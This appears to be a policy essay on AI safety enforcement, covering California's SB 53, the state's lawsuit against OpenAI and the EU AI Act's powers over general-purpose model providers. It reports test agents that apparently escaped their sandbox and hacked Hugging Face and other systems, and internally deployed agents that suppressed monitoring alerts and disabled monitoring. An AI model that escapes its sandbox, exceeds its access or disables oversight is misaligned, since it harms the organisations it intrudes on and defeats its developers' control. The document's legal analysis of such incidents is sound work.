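Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

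### OpenAI's call for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It proposed requiring "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", including conduct that could bypass another company's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

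A monitoring duty would fix a weakness in the law. The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an event, so a company that does not watch its models closely may never have anything to report. OpenAI learned of the July attack from its victim. But even if OpenAI had spotted the agents on the first day, monitoring alone would not have made the attack reportable, because the event still had to fit one of the four categories. To require reports of such attacks, the Legislature would also have to lower the harm threshold.

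OpenAI's motives are open to question, because a rule that imposed costs like its own on rivals would help it commercially. OpenAI said that its new security measures had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez cites the technology executive Darren Kimura, who said that smaller competitors might be less able to absorb the cost of such safeguards. That is a reason to examine how the duty would apply to smaller companies, but a monitoring rule could still be good even if it benefited OpenAI.

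The proposal also fits OpenAI's wider strategy. The company supported the New York and Illinois laws and favours what it calls "reverse federalism", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under this approach, states adopt compatible rules while Congress is deadlocked, and those rules eventually become the national standard.

### The missing risk tiers

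In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three more times, and this time the allegation concerned assessments. In May OpenAI had published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The framework divides risk into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A model can fall into one of three tiers in each category, although the tiers for manipulation are still undeveloped.

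*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project said OpenAI also had not published an assessment of loss-of-control risk for any of these releases. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

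The complaint about tiers is the weaker part of the allegation. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves the decision largely to the company. Omitting the tier also seems to have withheld little information about cyber risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classified Astra as "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The description of Tier 3 in the newer framework is almost the same.

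The loss-of-control allegation is stronger. OpenAI states in its framework, without the same qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also commits to recording the results of its assessments in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report. If OpenAI assessed the risk but left out the result, its transparency reports were arguably incomplete; if it did not assess the risk, it arguably violated its framework. The Attorney General could find out which happened by requesting the assessment.

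OpenAI could partly answer this by arguing that its existing tests covered some of the loss-of-control risk and that it had promised no settled method for the rest. The Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement, which the newer framework treats as one source of that risk, and OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI published no results on a model's ability to deceive or to evade monitoring, this argument would not explain their absence.

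OpenAI's two frameworks create another difficulty for the state. The safeguards in dispute in February came from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now says that document covers, among other things, practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and it designates only the newer document as its framework under SB 53. The state may therefore no longer be able to charge OpenAI with violating its framework for breaking a promise that appears only in the older document. OpenAI would still risk liability if it made a false statement about keeping that promise.

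### The investigation and the complaint

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company would provide information about the incident and its response, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

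About seven weeks later, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in an exploitable environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. The state calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies.

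Besides the Hugging Face attack, the complaint alleges unauthorised access to software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. International Business Times UK mentions a June 2026 incident in which OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites. According to the Associated Press, the state also cites OpenAI's report in October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That conduct seems closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack does, because the agents acted against their developer's monitoring during internal use.

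Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the complaint, says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "lost control", which could cover both an agent that briefly visited a forbidden website and one that broke into a company, so it is not a count of cyberattacks. If none of the incidents injured anyone or met the deception test, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of them.

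The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. In response to the subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the state received little of what OpenAI's staff had told one another. Internal messages and test logs would be far better evidence of whether anyone had noticed the warning signs.

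The suit gave Bonta stronger ways to get that evidence. Both sides in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office also asked informants to come forward when it announced the suit.

Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, and said that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He is right that other laboratories share the problem. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. That may be a good argument for regulating the whole industry, but it does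 not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

Before California filed its suit, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, the Associated Press reported. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Those cases concern how people used a released product, whereas California's concerns how OpenAI tested models before release.

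### Suing under older laws

The complaint's caption cites two general statutes. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code allows a public body to seek the abatement, or removal, of a public nuisance. The caption does not cite SB 53, so the state has not presented a violation of that act as a separate claim.

Bonta could still argue that OpenAI violated SB 53, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not name SB 53, but two of their allegations, that OpenAI misled the public and that it disregarded its own policies, resemble charges available under the act.

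OpenAI's framework contains at least one statement that might support such an argument. In the security section, OpenAI writes that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited access to outside networks. The state could call this misleading given the July attack. OpenAI would answer that the sandbox did restrict access by default and that the agents defeated it. It could add that the framework's risk-assessment process applies to internally used models only "in some cases". These respectable defences suggest why a prosecutor might prefer not to rely on SB 53.

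The older laws have other advantages for the state. Bonta does not have to show that any event was a critical safety incident, or that a vaguely worded framework required a particular precaution. He can also ask for orders that change how OpenAI works, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. In August, OpenAI asked the Legislature to require similar measures of every developer. The state also wants OpenAI to restore money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

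The nuisance claim may be difficult to prove. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the best-documented attack was on one company, which stopped it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or service availability, according to An ninh Thủ đô. The state relies instead on the danger to everyone who uses connected computer systems, including hospitals and power grids, and argues that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The outcome will depend largely on whether the court accepts such a risk as a nuisance before it has caused widespread damage.

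The fraud claim is simpler for the court to assess because it depends on comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, so other developers may become more cautious about publishing detailed accounts of their failures, particularly those the law does not require them to report.

If the case proceeds on these claims alone, the court may never have to interpret SB 53. A judgment could establish that careless testing is an unfair business practice without settling the Midas Project's questions about how a court should read an ambiguous framework and whether a developer breaks the law by not publishing an assessment its framework describes.

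## European Union powers over foreign and open-weight providers

California had to sue to get stronger means of obtaining evidence about OpenAI's testing. The European Commission can demand such evidence itself, test a model and require a company to take it off the EU market. It gained these powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. They work best against companies that want to keep earning money in Europe. They are less effective against a developer with no assets in the EU, and no regulator can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

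### The Commission's procedure

Four provisions of the AI Act give the European Commission these powers, and the Commission publishes their current wording as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. Most of the duties it enforces with them are in three other articles. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright for all general-purpose models, Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint an EU representative, and Article 55 requires providers to test systemic-risk models.

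| Step | When the Commission can use it | What the provider must do | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs information to assess compliance, or its scientific panel of independent experts makes a justified request | Supply its documentation and any other necessary information | Fine; incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers are also finable |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model through a software interface, source code or other technical means | Fine |
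| Measures (Article 93) | Measures are necessary and appropriate; for risk mitigation, an evaluation must also have raised serious concern | Comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act or failed at an earlier step | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement through courts in EU member states |

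A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer without proving that its testing was poor. It could therefore fine a company that answered detailed questions with blog posts and redacted emails, as California says OpenAI did in response to the state's subpoenas. Negligence is enough for liability, so a company could be fined for a false answer that its executives believed but carelessly failed to check.

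The European Commission's power to evaluate a model has no equivalent in the American laws. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, because the provider could otherwise see which tasks they used and prepare its next model for them.

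Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment. Until August, the Commission depended on companies to grant access to their models voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that the Commission was still pressing for access to Anthropic's Mythos model after OpenAI had granted access to one of its own.

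Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55, which covers testing of systemic-risk models. If a company tested such a model badly, the Commission would therefore have no clear power to order it to repeat the test. It could fine the company for breaching Article 55, or evaluate the model itself and request mitigation if the results were serious enough. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes requests for measures as a general way to enforce providers' obligations. That helps the Commission argue for a broader reading of Article 93, but a recital cannot add a power that the article leaves out.

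A settlement could partly avoid the problem. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs only an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. None of the Act's four enforcement provisions mentions interim measures, so a provider might argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the Act does not grant.

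Providers have procedural rights at each stage. Article 94 applies the rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the Commission's evidence unredacted, but may not show it to their client. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

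The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all the failures it lists, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent of turnover for withholding information or access.

### Information requests since August 2026

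By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fines, findings of non-compliance or formal proceedings against providers of general-purpose models. Its publicly known enforcement had consisted of requests for information.

The European Commission had said that informal compliance dialogues would remain its "first tool of choice" and that it could use formal powers where these fell short. But it sent its first information requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to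 Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), it left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them, so a company that received no request may still be under supervision.

Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. His firm acts as EU representative for AI providers, so he has seen the process from their side and has a commercial interest in it. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but may not give a misleading answer. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from others, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company for failing to comply, so the title probably does not make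 a reply optional.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on the summer's hacking incidents by 31 July, Foo (2026) reported, whereas California officials thought that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported to them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the inquiry as requests for information about safety, external evaluation and monitoring. It also quoted a Commission official's view that the Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, though some lawyers dispute this.

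On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained them to Portuguese journalists three days later. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that they had filed incident reports, but that she still lacked a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She also thought that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission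 cannot use information requests to obtain facts that a company never recorded.

In an open letter, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their objection that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to verify. Four months is a short time to build a case for a fine, so the absence of one proves little. The objection about verification is stronger, because the Commission can compare companies' written answers with one another but has announced no model evaluation that would show whether those answers are true.

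Limited staffing may explain some of this caution. Christoph writes that the unit overseeing systemic-risk models is small and that qualified independent evaluators are even fewer. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a provider can comply with Articles 53 and 55. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it.

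Signing the Code changes how the AI Office checks a company. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, while companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and must answer in greater detail. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a provider of a model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate another adequate way of complying. The Commission also considers commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

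The Commission can still question and penalize providers that sign the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before the Commission sent them the November questions. To penalize a signatory, the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act, because breaking the Code is not among the failures listed in Article 101. The Code makes a breach easier to prove because it gives the AI Office specific steps to check, including how hard a signatory must try to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities. A signatory that skipped one of those steps would have difficulty arguing that nobody could have expected it to take that step.

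Meta is the best-known company to have refused the Code. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The testing duty in Article 55 still applies to both companies. Meta has to explain its own method and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate, and the two could easily disagree about what the state of the art requires. Refusing the Code therefore brings closer supervision, but it may also make a violation harder for the Commission to prove.

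### Companies with no assets in the EU

According to the European Commission, the Act binds every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Before doing so, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

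A representative therefore gives the Commission an address, a set of documents and possibly a warning. The Commission can't fine the representative, because Article 101 applies only to providers. A company determined to ignore the Act can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. The Commission can fine the company for that too, but would have just as much trouble collecting the fine.

If a company has assets in the EU, national courts there will enforce a Commission fine against them. If it has none, the Commission would need help from a foreign court, and courts generally do not collect another government's penalties. European privacy regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company.

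A market restriction can work where a fine does not, because it threatens future income. Suppose a foreign developer has no European bank account but sells €40 million of access to its model each year to European businesses. It could leave a €15 million fine unpaid, but losing those customers would cost it far more. The developer might also defy the restriction, since Article 93 is addressed to providers and the penalty for disobeying is another fine. Its customers would probably be more cautious, because they have assets in Europe and would not want to depend on a model that the Commission had ordered the developer to withdraw. A developer with no European revenue would have little reason to comply with either sanction.

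### Models that anyone can download

The Act exempts some open-source providers from three duties. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence does not have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office or supply information to companies that build on the model. If the developer is foreign, it does not need a representative either. None of these exemptions applies if the model poses systemic risk, and the developer then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code's documentation commitments also exempt open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

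DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, shows how much depends on that classification. A common way to check a model against the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations is to multiply six by the number of active parameters and by the number of tokens, the pieces of text on which the model trained. For its V3 model, released in December 2024, DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

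6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, but it would have to make the case for doing so. V3 also benefits from a transition period, since full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The calculation has to be repeated for each newer model, and it relies on figures that the developer chooses to publish.

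It is unclear whether DeepSeek has notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model or appointed a representative under the Act. The August requests reached companies in Asia, but Borak does not name them. Providers and representatives file notifications through EU SEND, a confidential platform, as the European Commission explains, so outsiders cannot check the filings.

Suppose the Commission evaluated a future DeepSeek model, found that it gave serious help with biological weapons, and asked the company to withdraw it. DeepSeek could take down its download page and stop serving the model from its own computers, but it could not delete the copies that other people had already made. Those people could keep running the model, remove its safeguards with further training, and upload altered versions under new names. Because a recall could at most slow the model's spread, testing an open-weight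 model before release matters more than any later remedy.

The Commission can still reach some of the businesses that pass the model on. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that its guidelines help companies work out whether they count as a model's provider. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the provider's duties. A company that retrains a model heavily enough also becomes the provider of the new version. In both cases the Commission may have a European company to question and fine, but that company did not train the original model and may know little about how DeepSeek tested it.

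Businesses that use an unmodified model fall under different rules. The European Commission says the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, makes the AI Office the central overseer of AI systems built on general-purpose models. According to Christoph's account of the proposal, this applies only when one company makes both the model and the system. On that reading, the AI Office would supervise DeepSeek's own chatbot, while national authorities would generally supervise a French company's product built on a DeepSeek model.

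Websites that host model weights are harder to bring under Article 93, because storing a model does not obviously make the host its provider. The Commission might instead use the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission used that law on 2 December 2026 to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps that generate fake nude images. The AI Act's ban on such systems took effect the same day. The Act does not ban a model in the same way because its developer tested it badly, so a host would have less reason to remove it. The Commission's direct powers under the Digital Services Act also focus on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a specialised repository may not be that large.

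Open release gives regulators a considerable advantage because the AI Office can download the weights and test them on its own computers without asking the developer for access. The developer cannot watch the tests, limit the number of attempts or quietly replace the model with a safer version. Evaluators can retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and independent researchers can repeat the tests years later. The Commission would need a formal decision and the company's cooperation to test a closed model this thoroughly.

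Such tests would show what the released model can do, but not what DeepSeek had tested before release or what its staff knew. The Commission would need the company's records to learn that, and a company with no European presence could refuse to send them. The AI Office can download the model without anyone's permission, but it should consult the AI Board before testing it, because Article 93 allows the Office to request mitigation only after an evaluation under Article 92.

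## What data protection and platform enforcement predict for the AI Act

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the best evidence of how enforcement will go comes from two older EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since May 2018, and national authorities enforce it. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms. The DSA is the closer guide because, like the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, it is enforced by the Commission and requires companies to assess risks they create.

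### Fines under the GDPR

Regulators had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which also covers the UK. That total includes a €746 million fine on Amazon that a court annulled in March, so about €6.35 billion is a better figure. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) lists 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion up to 1 March. Both law firms rely largely on what authorities publish and probably miss many small fines. CMS added 440 fines in its latest yearly edition, whereas the European Data Protection Board counted 2,161 in 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*.

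The ten largest fines on the CMS list add up to €4.21 billion, or 69 per cent of its total, and went to four businesses: Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and Uber. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp received six of them, worth €2.74 billion. Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed nine of the ten, because the GDPR makes the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment the lead authority in cross-border cases, and many American technology companies chose Dublin for theirs.

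The privacy group noyb calculated from official figures that about 1.3 per cent of cases before data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. noyb files many complaints itself and wants tougher enforcement, and its figure mixes trivial complaints with serious ones. The rate is a poor guide to the AI Act in any case, because the AI Office supervises a small number of companies and does not have to work through complaints from millions of individuals.

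The large Irish investigations have often taken three to six years. The one into WhatsApp ran from December 2018 to September 2021, one into TikTok's data transfers to China from September 2021 to May 2025, and one into LinkedIn from August 2018 to October 2024.

Collecting the fines takes even longer. The Irish Data Protection Commission put its total fines at €4,038,254,500 in April 2026, and the broadcaster RTÉ reported that the commission had collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent. The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) explains that a company has 28 days to appeal and, under Irish law, owes nothing until a court has confirmed the fine, so most of the companies have not simply refused to pay.

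The Commission would probably have less difficulty than this gap suggests. An appeal to the EU courts does not automatically suspend a Commission fine, and companies usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while they litigate.

The Amazon case is a more useful warning. Luxembourg's authority fined the company in July 2021, and a court upheld the fine in March 2025. A year later a higher court annulled it because the authority had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently and had hardly considered other sanctions, according to CNA's *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*. The judges still agreed that Amazon had lacked a valid legal basis for its advertising practices, as Punto Informatico's *Violazione della privacy* notes, and Amazon had changed them by then. In August 2026, five years after the first decision, the authority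 was preparing a new one with its EU counterparts, RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026) reported.

The AI Act also allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. If the AI Office proved that a test was bad but had no evidence of what the company's staff knew or should have checked, it could lose in the same way.

### Clearview AI and the Italian fine on OpenAI

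Clearview AI built a search engine for faces by copying billions of photographs from the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was obeying the French order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argues that EU law does not apply to it because it has no premises or customers in the EU. None of the four authorities has announced collecting any of the €95.7 million.

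The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Both actions targeted people who might travel to Europe, because regulators could not collect money from the company. Clearview's case is weak evidence of how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would respond to enforcement, because they have European customers to lose.

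Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and age checks. In December 2024, the authority announced a €15 million fine and an order to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, and had failed to report a data breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and challenged it in court. A Rome court suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

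The temporary block changed OpenAI's product within a month, while the fine took 21 months to impose and was later overturned. The AI Office can similarly choose to restrict a model or fine its provider. A restriction would probably work faster, but it would give the provider a strong reason to seek an urgent court order to block it.

### Three DSA fines in three years

The European Commission publishes a dated list of its steps against each large platform. It opened its first proceedings in December 2023 and had fined three companies a total of €870 million by early December 2026.

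| Company | Proceedings opened | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine on 5 December 2025, after 718 days; a further investigation since January 2026 |
| TikTok | 19 February, 22 April and 17 December 2024 | Binding commitments in August 2024 and December 2025; other findings still preliminary |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | Binding commitments in June 2025; €550 million fine on 20 July 2026, after 858 days |
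| Meta | 30 April and 16 May 2024 | Binding commitments on 30 November 2026; other findings still preliminary |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine on 28 May 2026, after 574 days; a second preliminary finding in November |
| Four pornography sites | 27 May 2025 | Preliminary findings against three in March 2026 |
| Shein, Snapchat, Booking.com | February, March and October 2026 | Open |

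The Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach by 3 December, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, which also reports that the Commission is often criticised as too hesitant. The Commission answers that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. The Amazon judgment supports the first point, and the settlements are some evidence for the second. Meta, for example, promised to give users accessible ways to complain, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

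### The X decision

The Commission's case against X initially covered a broad set of duties, including identifying and addressing systemic risks (Pingen, 2024, *First Formal Proceedings Launched by Commission under DSA*). The decision two years later was much narrower. It found three failings that an outsider can observe without knowing what X's staff thought: X's blue checkmark misled users about whether an account was verified, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it restricted researchers' access to public data.

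To build its case against X, the Commission calculated that X's reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). It also demanded internal documents and relied on several sets of evidence from civil society groups (Alaphilippe, 2026, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). The Commission rejected X's argument that the law needed more guidelines before it could be enforced. AI developers could make the same argument about an Article 55 duty to reflect "the state of the art".

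The Commission addressed the decision to Elon Musk personally and to three companies, including X's ultimate parent, X.AI Holdings. It reasoned that a controlling shareholder can be part of the "provider". If the courts accept this reasoning, the Commission might try to use it against the owners of an AI company too.

X appealed in February 2026, alleging a superficial investigation, procedural errors and violations of its rights of defence (The Brussels Times, *X appeals €120m EU fine over digital services breaches*). The appeal did not stop X from making changes. It also submitted a plan to correct the breaches it was fined for, which the Commission accepted in July. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X before the EU's General Court. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to legislate and a solid case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend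 its stand against X*). The court has not yet ruled.

### What carries over to the AI Act

Large companies will almost certainly litigate, and may do so well before any fine. Amazon and Zalando sued over whether the DSA's strictest rules covered them. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta, TikTok and Google filed five cases over the fees that fund their supervision. An AI developer could similarly begin by disputing that its model poses systemic risk. The Commission has a good record in such cases. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists General Court defeats for Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat, though Amazon and Zalando have appealed.

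The Temu and AliExpress fines were both for bad risk assessments, and the Temu case was the quickest of the three. This complicates what the X case suggests, that documentary failures are easier to prove than substantive ones. According to Virkkunen, Temu's assessment underestimated concrete risks and lacked specificity and solid evidence. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* explains that the Commission objected, among other things, to AliExpress's reliance on a single measure that did not show whether illegal listings were appearing or returning. An AI developer that based its conclusion about biological weapons on one multiple-choice test would be open to much the same criticism.

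The Commission could prove the case against Temu because it had a cheap way to check the company's claims. *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that an independent testing organisation bought products from the site, and that a very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic electrical safety tests. The equivalent for the AI Office is to evaluate the model, but without an agreed standard like the one for chargers, the company could dispute the method as well as the result.

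The Temu case may be a model for how the AI Office orders its cases. The Commission first fined Temu for assessing its risks badly and only later, in November 2026, made preliminary findings that it had done too little to reduce them (Soares 2026, *Black Friday Comes With a Price*). The AI Office could likewise start with missing or implausible assessments and leave the harder argument about adequate safeguards for a second case.

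Temu objected that the fine concerned its first assessment, in 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. An AI developer would have a stronger case for this objection, because it might have replaced the model several times before the Commission reached a decision.

### What is different

The AI Act has a central enforcer for general-purpose models, which removes one cause of delay under the GDPR, the dependence on one national authority. But the DSA also has a central enforcer, and its first fine still took two years. The small number of regulated companies is also less of an advantage than it seems, since the DSA's strictest rules cover only a few dozen services and many cases against them remain open.

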